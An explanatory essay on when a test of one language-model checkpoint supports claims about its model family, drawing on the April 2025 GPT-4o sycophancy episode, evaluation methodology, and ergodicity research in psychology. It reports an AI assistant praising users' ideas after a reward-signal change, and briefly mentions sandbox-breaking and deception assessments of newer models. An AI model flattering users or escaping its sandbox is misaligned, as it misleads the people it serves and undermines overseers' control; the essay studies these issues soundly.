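# When a test of one AI model supports claims about its model family

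## What an evaluation tests: checkpoints, variants, personas and families

To evaluate a language model, someone gives it a set of prompts or tasks and scores the output. Developers evaluate their models before release, and universities, government institutes and journalists test them afterwards. The tester always works with one version of a model under particular settings. Readers usually want to know whether a product deserves trust or whether a company's models share a fault, and people reporting the results often generalize from the version tested to the whole product or to the company's other models. Whether the evidence supports this depends on what the versions have in common and where the behaviour came from.

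In April 2025, OpenAI's chat assistant, ChatGPT, ran by default on a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April, and users soon complained that the assistant praised almost any idea they put to it. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. On Tuesday The Decoder (2025) relayed a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that free users already had the earlier version back and paying users would get it later that day.

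Suppose a tester had collected a dozen ChatGPT conversations full of unearned praise on the Saturday, and an editor had published them under the headline "GPT models flatter their users". The transcripts would have been genuine, but a colleague who repeated the test early on Monday would have been talking to the same network under different instructions, and by Wednesday to a different network, all under the name GPT-4o. Actual news coverage varied in how broadly it attributed the sycophancy. VentureBeat (2025) attributed it to ChatGPT in its headline and to one GPT-4o update in its text, while The Decoder's headline mentioned only the update.

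### How a released model comes about

In pretraining, the first stage of work on a model, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Training adjusts the network's weights, a very large collection of numbers that its output depends on. The result is the *base model*, which continues the text it is given. If someone types in a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions in the same style, because the developer hasn't yet trained it to act as an assistant.

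OpenAI describes two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, the developer rates them using reward signals such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The choice and relative strength of these signals shape the model's final behaviour. For the second stage, developers of open models often use preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

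Training produces many sets of saved weights, and someone has to choose which set to release. OpenAI's staff test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into a single candidate. The candidate goes through automated tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. In April 2025, the automated tests and the user trial looked good. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the candidate.

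The weights are only part of the product. The developer adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message. It may also add tools, a memory of earlier conversations, and filters that block certain requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 with filters on cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when the filters block a request, an older model answers instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. A tester who sends Fable many biology questions may therefore get a score that combines answers from Fable and Opus 5.

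### Units, from a single conversation to a lineage

The smallest unit is a *run*, which is one conversation or task from start to finish, with one set of weights and one group of settings. In the sycophancy benchmark from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a run is a ten-turn conversation in which a second model plays the user and adapts its five messages to the replies. Chat products normally pick each token at random according to the probabilities the network computes, so two runs with the same opening message can end quite differently.

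A *configuration* is everything besides the weights that shapes a model's output: the system prompt, reasoning mode, tools, filters and settings that control the random choice of tokens. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models under two system prompts each, for a total of sixteen configurations.

A *persona* is the character that a model presents, whether by default or because a prompt or training asked for it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the April episode, described the update as an attempt to improve the model's "default personality" and announced that users would be able to choose between several default personalities. A persona differs from a configuration, which is a list of settings that an engineer can write down, because it is a pattern in the model's behaviour to which both the weights and the settings contribute.

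A *checkpoint*, or snapshot, is a set of model weights saved at one point in training. A single product name often covers several checkpoints. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted from OpenAI's account that the GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. Each update involved new post-training, so the name had covered at least six checkpoints in a year.

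A *variant* is any model made by further training or altering a given base model, such as the released assistant or a version that a hospital fine-tunes on its own records. A base model and all its descendants form a *lineage*. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, list 13 checkpoints from five lineages. They count Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 separately, although the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 from the base weights of Meta's Llama 3.1. If lineages are counted by shared base weights, these two are one lineage and the total is four.

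The word "instance" is ambiguous in this literature. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) uses "model instance" for a trained network, identified by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Engineers also use "instance" for one running copy of a model, so a thousand simultaneous conversations are a thousand instances of one checkpoint. A claim about "all instances" therefore means something very different in each usage. The terms "checkpoint" and "run" avoid this problem.

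### Five senses of "family"

The term "family" is even looser. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, define a family as the models that one provider has released. But the five families in their study are narrower, each a single series: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. Google's Gemini models would belong to the same family as Gemma 2 under the definition, but the study's grouping would exclude even an earlier generation of Gemma.

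At least five senses are in use, and Anthropic's models show how much they differ. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and only vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for the preceding release, likewise describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one model. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are three other models that share a version number. Runeval's *Model Radar* (2026) dates their launches to 22 September, 28 September and 7 October, respectively.

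| Sense of "family" | Example among Anthropic's models, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Same developer | Every Claude model, old and new |
| Same product name | Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 |
| Same generation number | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
| Same base weights | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, perhaps with others |
| Same recipe at several sizes | Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 are the natural candidates, but the names do not settle it |

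The models related to Fable 5.2 by name are thus not the same as those related to it by weights. Its version number does not show whether Anthropic trained the base model of Fable 5.1 further or pretrained a new one. Other developers' model names are no more informative. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI launched on the same day at very different prices, and four Google models that share the label Gemini 4. Such models may share a number because they share training, or only because of a marketing plan.

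Open models show the extremes more clearly, because their developers publish how they made them. Pythia is a suite of small research models. Trott used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each size that started from different random values and trained on the same data. Those 36 models form a family by developer, name, generation and recipe, but no two share base weights, so they are 36 lineages. By contrast, Tülu 3 and Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant have the same base weights but different developers, names and post-training.

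### From one checkpoint to the rest of the family

With these units in place, the reasoning behind the editor's headline comes apart into four premises and a conclusion.

1. The checkpoint showed behaviour B in the test.
2. The result reflects a stable tendency of the checkpoint, which extends beyond the configuration in the test.
3. The tendency comes from something that the family shares.
4. Nothing in the other members' training removes or masks it.

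Therefore, the other members of the family show B.

This is an *argument from shared causes*, in which we infer that other models behave the same way because they share the causes of the behaviour. Any of the four premises can be false.

Even though the tester has the transcripts, the truth of premise 1 depends on what counts as B. Pulipaka and colleagues complain that many benchmarks treat any acknowledgement of a user's feelings as giving way, so that ordinary sympathy scores as sycophancy. They therefore score sympathy and giving way on separate scales. Yao and colleagues distinguish two behaviours that are both called sycophancy: leaning towards an answer that the user suggested in the question, and dropping an answer already given when the user objects. If the tester measured the first and the headline writer meant the second, the conclusion is about a different behaviour from the one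 tested.

Premise 2 concerns generalizing from one configuration to others. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI says the new system prompt it introduced on Sunday night mitigated much of the harm, although the weights had not changed. Saturday's flattery therefore came from the weights and the instructions together, so testing a claim about the checkpoint requires repeated runs under each of several prompts.

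Some published inferences need only this premise. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports the result of an automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5, and adds that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. If the two products run on identical weights, the inference is from one configuration of a model to another, and it does not have to account for differences in training. Fable's safeguards, which include handing some requests to another model, could still change the behaviour. They might well improve it, but that would be a separate finding.

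Premise 3 requires a view about what caused the behaviour. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the April update, each harmless on its own, had together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If this is right, the excess flattery came from a single round of post-training and earlier GPT-4o checkpoints did not share its cause, so the headline about GPT models fails on this premise. A milder headline might survive, because many developers reward answers that people like, which could make all their models somewhat prone to flattery. The premise therefore needs a cause strong enough to explain the degree of flattery claimed.

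The cause of a tendency also determines which sense of "family" is relevant. If the tendency comes from pretraining, the natural group is the lineage. If it comes from a post-training recipe, it may appear wherever a developer applies that recipe, even to quite different base weights. If it comes from the system prompt, the claim applies to the product, whichever checkpoint it runs on. If a report says only "the family," readers will tend to assume it means the brand.

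Premise 4 is about models that nobody has tested. Later training can remove a tendency, or it can mask it so that it appears only under unusual prompts. Masking may be good enough for a customer who wants to know how next month's model will behave, but not for someone who worries about misuse or rare situations. In either case the tester needs to know how the developer trained the other members of the family, and outsiders usually don't. Trott and colleagues point out that most providers of closed models do not publish even a model's size, the quantity of its training text, or whether and how they tuned it to follow instructions. An outside tester can strengthen the first two premises by testing the same checkpoint further, but cannot establish the other two that way.

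Doubts about the premises also accumulate. Suppose a reader is certain of premise 1 and gives each of the remaining three a probability of 80%, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The conclusion is at least that likely, since the other members of the family might flatter users even if a premise is false, but 51% is well below the confidence a headline conveys.

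### Testing many members instead

A tester can also set causes aside and test more of the group. The *argument from sampling* infers that other models behave alike because enough members of the group were tested. Trott and colleagues took this approach with the false-belief task, which checks whether a model's predictions take account of what a character in a story could have seen. An earlier study had used a single closed model that is no longer in service. The new study gave the same passages to 41 open models, and 14 of them responded to the character's state of knowledge. Accepting that proportion doesn't require a theory of why those 14 differ from the other 27.

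The argument needs a sample that resembles the group. Trott asks what a representative sample of language models would be and finds no clear principles for choosing one. The claim a sample can support also depends on which models are in it. The eight models in FIGS come mostly from different developers, so they suit a claim about leading assistants in 2026 but provide little evidence of how much any one developer's models vary. A claim about the Claude models would require testing several of them, and because related models provide overlapping information, ten Claude models may provide only as much information as a smaller number of unrelated models.

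In practice, the two arguments support each other. Testing several variants from one lineage directly checks premises 3 and 4. Knowledge of causes helps a tester decide which differences the sample should cover, and Trott suggests differences in architecture, training data and initial parameters.

Even a large sample cannot include models that do not exist yet. A November 2026 article by Ariane Stürmer, published in Bulgarian by БНТ Новини as *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* ("When artificial intelligence agrees with us even when we are wrong"), covers a study in which researchers from Würzburg put 192 questions to chatbots from several companies. In each question, a person defends their own manipulative or reckless conduct and asks for approval. Stürmer warns that the tested models were at least a year old, so the study cannot show which chatbot is the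 most honest today. She also writes that sycophancy probably exists in all models, including the newest, and cites Google's own tests of its latest Gemini model in support. The Würzburg results support conclusions about new, untested models only if whatever made the old ones agreeable is still at work, which is premise 3.

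## Why group results may not describe individuals: ergodicity in psychology

Trott and colleagues' result on the false-belief task, 14 models out of 41, describes a group. The proportion alone doesn't show how any particular model arrives at its answers. Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model, because they usually measure many people a few times each, but their theories are often about what happens within one person.

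### Persons and populations

Psychologists call research idiographic when it tries to understand one individual, and nomothetic when it looks for general laws. Early studies often did both. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) cites a history of the field by Danziger, who found that virtually all studies in experimental psychology journals before the First World War attributed their results to particular people, identified by name, letter or initials. Over the following decades, researchers replaced this approach with one rooted in the social statistics of crime, suicide and poverty. They gave questionnaires to large groups and studied each group as a whole.

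A law about everyone doesn't have to come from a sample average, although "nomothetic" now usually suggests research on large samples. A researcher can also study people one at a time and look for patterns that recur, as *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* (Uher, Arnulf and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

Some questions require studying a group. Estimating how common depression is, for example, requires data on many people. An IQ score also depends on a population, because a score of 115 means that someone is one standard deviation above the average, and no scan of that person's brain could confirm or refute it. Problems arise when the question is about one person but the data describe differences between people. Lundh describes a review by Richters of 39 longitudinal studies from eleven leading journals. All of them began with questions about individuals, switched to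 statistics on the whole sample, and then discussed individuals again, without explaining either switch.

### Molenaar's two conditions

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar published a manifesto for bringing the person back into psychology. His argument rests on ergodicity, an idea physicists have used since the nineteenth century to relate an average over many particles to an average over time. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2021), in *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity*, explain it using a spreadsheet with a row for each of 100 people and a column for each of 100 days. The average of one column describes the population on one day, and the average of one row describes one person over time. If the process is ergodic, the two averages are equal, and so are the corresponding variances and correlations. Heino and colleagues note that if smoking were ergodic, a survey finding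 that 20% of people smoke would imply, implausibly, that everyone is a smoker for 20% of their life.

Molenaar's argument requires two conditions:

1. *Homogeneity*: every individual follows the same dynamics, meaning that one statistical model, with the same parameters, describes how each person's scores arise and change.
2. *Stationarity*: each individual's statistics are constant over time, including the average, the spread and the way today's score depends on yesterday's.

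When both conditions hold, measuring 100 people on one day is statistically equivalent to measuring one person on 100 days. If either condition fails, the results may differ, and a relationship across people may be weaker than the one within a person or have the opposite direction.

Learning breaks stationarity by definition. If a trainee's typing speed rises from 30 to 60 words a minute over a year, her average for the year doesn't describe her speed in January or December. Development usually breaks homogeneity as well, because people improve at different rates and in different ways. Heino and colleagues, who study how people change their habits, observe that the homogeneity condition almost rules out their subject from the start.

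### Three typists

A standard illustration, which Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, take from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker, concerns typing speed and typing errors. Suppose three typists each complete three sessions, with these invented results for speed in words per minute and errors per 1,000 words:

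| Typist | Unhurried | Normal pace | Hurried | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35 wpm, 17 errors | 40 wpm, 17 errors | 45 wpm, 20 errors | 40 wpm, 18 errors |
| Ben | 55 wpm, 7 errors | 60 wpm, 10 errors | 65 wpm, 10 errors | 60 wpm, 9 errors |
| Cleo | 75 wpm, 5 errors | 80 wpm, 5 errors | 85 wpm, 8 errors | 80 wpm, 6 errors |

The correlation between the typists' averages uses each typist's deviations from the group averages of 60 words and 11 errors. These deviations are −20, 0 and +20 for speed, and +7, −2 and −5 for errors. The products of the paired deviations sum to −140 + 0 − 100 = −240. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, √(800 × 78) ≈ 250, gives a correlation of −0.96, so faster typists make fewer errors.

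Ana's deviations from her own average are −5, 0 and +5 for speed, and −1, −1 and +2 for errors. Their products add up to 15, so the correlation is 15 / √(50 × 6), or 0.87. Ben's and Cleo's figures also give 0.87. All three make more errors when hurrying.

Both results come from the same nine sessions. MATILDA's *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation*, a methods guide from Utrecht University, explains that they differ because the two correlations use different deviations. Across the three typists, an extra 10 words a minute goes with about three fewer errors, but a manager who therefore told Ana to type 10 words a minute faster should expect her to make about three more errors.

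Most studies measure each person once, which mixes the two relationships. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, describes the resulting correlation as a weighted sum of the correlation between persons and the correlation within them. Write *b* for the share of a variable's variance that lies between persons. Then:

r(cross-sectional) = r(between) × √(b₁b₂) + r(within) × √((1 − b₁)(1 − b₂))

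For the typists, *b* is 0.94 for speed and 0.93 for errors, so the weights are about 0.93 and 0.06. The weighted correlations sum to −0.84, the same correlation that results from pooling all nine sessions and ignoring who typed which. This total barely reflects the effect of hurrying. The weights need not add up to one. If 90% of the variance in one variable and 10% in the other lay between persons, both weights would be 0.3, and two correlations of 0.5 would combine into a cross-sectional correlation of 0.3.

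### What repeated measurements of people show

To check whether real data behave like the typists, Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six samples from the United States and the Netherlands in which people had repeatedly reported on themselves or worn heart monitors. In one sample, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety or depressive disorder, answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. The team calculated each correlation for each person over time, and then across all 78 people at each of 78 measurement occasions.

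The two methods mostly gave similar average scores, but their correlations matched less often. Depressed mood and loss of pleasure had a mean correlation of 0.75 across people and 0.47 within them, while fear and avoidance of activities had 0.46 and 0.23. The team found that the typical correlation matched in four of nine comparisons, mostly those involving positive and negative mood.

Fear and avoidance is the example with the clearest practical implications. Clinicians commonly think that people keep avoiding things because avoidance briefly relieves their fear. Lundh notes that the correlation between fear and avoidance was always positive across people. Within individuals, however, one subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people showed a negative one and seemed more likely to approach a situation when afraid. A therapist who assumed the group pattern would misunderstand those patients.

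The study's best-known claim is that variance is up to four times larger within individuals than within groups. Although the abstract uses the word "variance", the figure is a ratio between the standard deviations of two sets of correlations. For fear and avoidance, the standard deviation was 0.23 for the correlations of the 78 individuals and 0.11 for the group correlations from the 78 occasions. The ratio of four comes from a sample of depressed patients, where the standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.07.

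In *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*, Hamaker and Ryan call the concern that Fisher and colleagues drew from this comparison "ill informed", and the objection in their title looks right. The group correlations come from the same people on different occasions, so sampling error accounts for much of their spread. For a correlation of 0.46 among 78 people, the usual formula, (1 − r²)/√(n − 1), gives a chance spread of about 0.09, close to the observed 0.11. Recruiting more people would shrink that spread and raise the ratio, even if nobody's psychology were different.

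People do seem to differ in how closely their avoidance follows their fear, though the factor of four is a poor measure of how much. With about 130 reports per person, the same formula predicts a chance spread of roughly 0.08 in the correlations between fear and avoidance, far below the observed 0.23. Successive reports from one person tend to resemble each other, which could make the formula underestimate the chance spread, but the spread was still 0.21 after Fisher and colleagues removed that dependence.

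More recent work has found reversals like the typists'. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analyzed brain scans of more than 4,000 children and adolescents who were pressing buttons in response to arrows and trying to stop when a signal appeared. The researchers related reaction time to brain activity across the sample, using each child's averages, and then within each child from trial to trial. In several brain networks, the direction of the association changed between the two analyses. A study that used only the children's averages could have been wrong about whether a child's activity in those networks is higher or lower during a slow response.

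Molenaar and Campbell studied a related question about personality using factor analysis, which identifies a small number of underlying dimensions that account for which test answers rise and fall together. Across large samples, answers to personality questionnaires tend to fall into five groups, called the Big Five, which include extraversion and neuroticism. Molenaar and Campbell instead analysed individuals who had each filled in such a questionnaire many times. Lundh reports that they found two, three or four factors depending on the person, and that the questions grouped differently from one person to the next.

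A defender of the Big Five can fairly reply that the theory was always about lasting differences between people, and a trait that stays constant in someone can't produce any day-to-day variation for a factor analysis to find. Knowing that Ana is more extraverted than Ben remains useful even if Ana's moods don't vary along an extraversion dimension. The result counts against the stronger claim that the five factors are parts of every person's mind that together govern how that person varies.

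### When group results still help

In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried argue that ergodicity guarantees that group findings carry over to individuals, but that findings can also carry over without it. Fisher and colleagues had written that ergodicity was required. Adolf and Fried describe a continuum between ergodic and non-ergodic processes, along which group and individual results may agree once a researcher accounts for certain differences. They call this conditional equivalence.

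The typists' averages differ, so they fail the homogeneity condition. But if a researcher subtracts each typist's own average and then pools the nine sessions, the correlation is 0.87, which is correct for Ana, Ben and Cleo alike. This works because the three differ in skill but respond to hurrying in much the same way. The researcher needs more than one session per typist and has to know that skill is the difference to remove.

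Random assignment can serve a similar purpose without repeated measurements. If a researcher randomly picks half of a large group of typists and tells them to hurry, the two halves will have about the same mix of skill, so any difference in errors will come from the instruction. Adolf and Fried use this reasoning to explain why a clinical trial can guide a patient's treatment. They add that the result applies to the average person and assumes stability over time.

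*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* distinguishes what is true on average from what is true of most people, using cortisol, a stress hormone, as an example. Groups of people with mood disorders have higher cortisol on average, but when researchers followed 30 individuals, the link between mood and cortisol varied greatly among them. In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, Speelman and McGann (2020) recommend that psychologists examine how many people in a sample show an effect. In an experiment that tests everyone under both conditions, this takes almost no extra work, because the researcher already has the data. Psychologists still often report only the group result, as McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) complain.

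Researchers can sometimes learn about processes within persons from a single measurement per person. *Equilibrium Causal Models* (Ryan and Dablander, 2025) sets out conditions under which this is possible. A researcher who relies on this approach has to argue that the conditions hold.

Molenaar's argument therefore holds up mostly as a rule about the burden of proof. Researchers who claim that a correlation across people also holds within each person need to show it, because Fisher's data and the brain scans both contain cases where assuming it would have led to a mistake. Strict ergodicity is so demanding that a difference in two people's averages is enough to violate it, so calling a psychological process non-ergodic is not very informative. It is more useful to ask how the individuals differ and whether the study could have detected those differences.

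### Factors and trait correlations across AI models

Unlike a person, a saved checkpoint of a language model doesn't change over time. If a tester keeps the configuration fixed and starts each run afresh, the hundredth run has the same statistical properties as the first. A thousand simultaneous runs then provide the same information as a thousand consecutive ones, which is ergodicity in its original sense. Ergodicity can fail when a developer changes the model behind a product name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. It can also fail within a conversation, where each reply depends on what came before.

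Different models are not interchangeable in this way, so the psychologists' problem applies to them. Suppose a researcher collects the scores of 100 models on a dozen benchmarks and finds that models good at one tend to be good at the rest. A factor analysis might well produce one dominant factor, which the researcher could naturally call general ability. This factor would summarise how the models differ, and a buyer could reasonably use it to guess how a model will do on a benchmark nobody has run. But it would not show that each model contains a general ability that it uses for all the tasks.

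Suppose that arithmetic and translation depend on entirely separate parts of every network, but that developers who spend more on training get better results at both. If training budget accounts for 80% of the variance in each score, and the rest is unrelated, the two scores will correlate at 0.8 across models. Within one checkpoint the budget is fixed, so it can't make the scores vary together. Damaging the part that does arithmetic would leave translation untouched. The same correlation could arise if both tasks relied on the same parts of the network, and you couldn't tell from the scores alone which was true.

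The choice of models also affects how strong the general factor is. If the researcher kept only models with similar training budgets, the correlation in this example would fall towards zero, although no model would have changed. When a sample runs from tiny research models to the largest commercial ones, a strong general factor may largely reflect that range.

The same caution applies to correlations between behavioural tendencies. Suppose that, across many developers' assistants, the more sycophantic ones refuse fewer requests. A developer might conclude that making its own model less sycophantic will make it refuse more. But the correlation could arise because some companies train their assistants to please users in every respect and others don't. Making one model less sycophantic might not change how often it refuses, or might make it refuse less. The developer is in the same position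 as Ana's manager, and has to change the one model and measure both behaviours again.

A tester can do something similar from outside the model by varying the system prompt and recording which tendencies change together. This is like following one typist through several sessions, and it can reveal a relationship that a comparison of many models would miss or reverse. It doesn't show what inside the network produces the relationship. Lundh likewise treats research on mechanisms in people as a separate branch from research on persons, with its own methods. For a language model, research on mechanisms means examining or altering the network's internal workings.

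Inferring from an individual to a group is no safer. If a tester finds that one checkpoint flatters more whenever a prompt makes it more cautious, the result describes how that checkpoint responds to prompts. It doesn't show that the more cautious members of its family flatter more, just as Ana's errors when hurrying don't show that fast typists are careless.

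## When one case is enough to support a general claim

Ana's typing sessions settle some general claims, though they can't show how typists in general respond to hurrying. Her average of 40 words a minute refutes the claim that all typists average at least 50. How much one case can establish depends on the claim's logical form and on what we already know about how alike the group's members are.

### Four forms of claim

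Suppose a company sells ten assistants, Heron 1 to Heron 10, all made from one base model but each given different post-training. A tester asks Heron 4 factual questions and objects whenever it answers correctly. Call a model *pliable* if, under its default settings, it abandons the correct answer in more than half of these conversations. After several hundred runs, the tester concludes that Heron 4 is pliable.

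| Claim | What the result for Heron 4 does |
|---|---|
| Some Heron model is pliable | Proves it |
| All Heron models are pliable | Leaves it open, though one model that isn't pliable would refute it |
| Heron models are usually pliable | Supports it a little or a lot, depending on how alike the models are |
| Heron models differ in pliability | Nothing, until someone tests a second model |

Capability claims often have the form "some member of the family can do B". If Heron 4 solves a new mathematical problem, and the tester has ruled out a leaked solution or a lucky guess, then some Heron model can solve it, even if the other nine fail.

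How much such a proof matters depends on what people believed beforehand. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, a critique of reasoning from single brain-damaged patients, argues that proving something exists is important when most people believed it couldn't. Otherwise the proof has limited use, because it doesn't show that the thing is universal or even common. Few people would be surprised that one chatbot in ten gives way under pressure. But if Heron's developer had promised that no model in the series would explain how to forge a prescription, a single transcript of Heron 4 doing so would refute the promise.

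A single model that isn't pliable refutes the claim that all Heron models are pliable. A tester needs more than one conversation to identify such a model, because even a pliable model may keep its answer almost half the time. If Heron 7 keeps its answer in 80 of 100 conversations, it is almost certainly not pliable, which would make the claim false.

It is harder to show that a model never does something, because a single counterexample refutes the claim and no number of runs without one can prove it. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, the probability of not seeing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, so 100 runs of Heron 7 without a dropped answer would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 3%.

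Showing that models in a series differ requires testing at least two of them, with enough runs of each. Suppose Heron 4 drops its answer in 60 of 100 conversations and Heron 9 in 50 of 100. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. A gap of 40 points would show that the series isn't uniform. If the two models behaved alike, the other eight in the series could still be different.

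### One piece of metal and one islander

The claim people most often want to make from a single test is "Members usually do B", which is also the hardest to assess. In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases a vast number of agreeing instances hardly helps. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) proposed in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that much of the answer is how uniform people believe a kind of thing to be in a given kind of property.

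They tested whether people reason this way by asking 46 psychology students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The explorer finds a rare element called floridium, a bird called the shreeble and a man from a tribe called the Barratos. The floridium conducts electricity and burns with a green flame. The bird is blue and nests in a eucalyptus tree. The man is brown-skinned and obese. For each property, the students estimated what percentage of all floridium, shreebles or Barratos would share it and explained their guess. Some students read about one example of each kind, and others read about three or twenty, all with the same properties.

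Students who read about a single sample of floridium most often estimated that 100% of floridium conducts electricity. Those who read about a single tribesman most often gave an estimate of 100% for his skin colour too. They were more cautious about generalising from the same man's obesity, and students who read about twenty obese men were still cautious. Averaged over the three sample sizes, the published estimates work out at about 94% for conductivity, 94% for skin colour and 58% for obesity.

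The students' explanations fit this pattern. Of the 46 students, 31 said that the element would be uniform in conductivity, and 31 said that the tribe would vary in obesity. Larger samples clearly raised the estimates for obesity but had little effect where the students expected uniformity. Ten students complained that a sample was too small, and nine of those complaints were about the birds or the man's weight.

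This is sensible reasoning, given what the students knew. Chemistry gives us a reason to expect samples of one element to conduct electricity alike, whereas people in any society eat, work and age differently. A little probability theory shows how much such knowledge matters. Let *p* be the share of all assistants on the market that are pliable, and let *ρ* be the correlation in pliability between two models from the same series. Once a tester has found one pliable model, the probability that another model from its series is pliable is

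p + ρ(1 − p).

Suppose 30% of all assistants are pliable and a test finds that Heron 4 is one of them. If models in a series are no more alike than unrelated models (ρ = 0), the probability that Heron 5 is pliable stays at 30%. The same result raises it to 44% with a correlation of 0.2 and to 93% with 0.9. The tester can't estimate ρ from Heron 4 alone, however many runs they add, so they need tests of other models or knowledge of how the developer made the series.

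The value of *ρ* also varies with the behaviour. If all ten Heron models use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, then testing one model is enough to find out how they all split the word "strawberry", as in the floridium question. Whether a model gives way to objections may depend on its post-training, which differs across the series, so that question is closer to the one about the islander's weight.

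People can be wrong about how uniform a group is. In an earlier experiment by Quattrone and Jones, students at Princeton and Rutgers watched a video of one student making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with others. They generalised more from that choice when they thought the student attended the other university. Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 Michigan students, who saw supposed students of Michigan or Ohio State. Participants again generalised more about the other university, but the difference was only marginally significant. Half of the participants had also been asked to list the most common degree subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university before watching. They generalised more than the rest, although the lists contained no information about whether students like to wait alone. Similarly, a reader who knows the Heron models only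 by their common name may think they are more alike than an engineer who has worked on all ten would.

People can also forget that what they saw was only a sample. In another experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, participants read about David, a school-leaver choosing between two colleges. His friends at the first were happy and his friends at the second complained, but he spent a day at each and preferred the second. In one group, 74% of participants advised him to choose the second. Another group also read that David had picked what to see by dropping a pencil onto a list. Only 56% of them gave the same advice, even though random selection makes his visits better evidence. The detail seems to have reminded them that a day's visit shows only some of what happens on a campus. A vivid transcript of one conversation with Heron 4 can lead readers to make the same mistake about Heron 4 itself,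 even before they generalise to the series.

### Caramazza's case for studying single patients

Cognitive neuropsychology draws conclusions about the normal mind from people with brain damage, and people in the field have argued about single cases for decades. If one patient can read familiar words aloud but can't read invented ones such as "blick", many researchers would conclude that the normal reading system, in every literate adult, handles the two in partly separate ways.

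Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, defended such conclusions and argued that single patients were the right basis for them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. *Separable parts.* The normal system for a task such as reading has distinct components, and brain damage can impair one while leaving others working.
2. *Universality.* People without brain damage share the same basic architecture for the task.
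3. *Transparency.* Damage removes or weakens components and doesn't create new ones, so a patient's performance shows the normal system with something missing.
4. *Unknown damage.* Researchers can't know in advance which component a patient has lost. They have to work it out from that patient's own pattern of successes and errors.

One patient can reveal components of the normal system. An average over several patients may mix different kinds of damage and describe none of the patients, even when they all have the same diagnosis.

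The patient shows only that one reading system can lose the ability to read invented words and keep the ability to read familiar ones. The conclusion extends to everyone under the assumption of universality, because if all normal reading systems have the same structure, whatever is true of the structure of one is true of the rest. The students reasoned the same way about the conductivity of floridium.

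Critics have therefore concentrated on universality, the assumption that everyone shares one architecture. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* objects to this assumption because the patient's results can't establish it. Defenders of single-case research reply that the rest of cognitive psychology needs the same assumption. An experimenter who averages the response times of forty students and then describes "the" reading system also assumes that all forty have the same one. This is a fair comparison of methods, but it doesn't show that universality is true. People learn to read in different scripts and by different teaching methods, so a shared architecture is less certain for reading than for colour vision.

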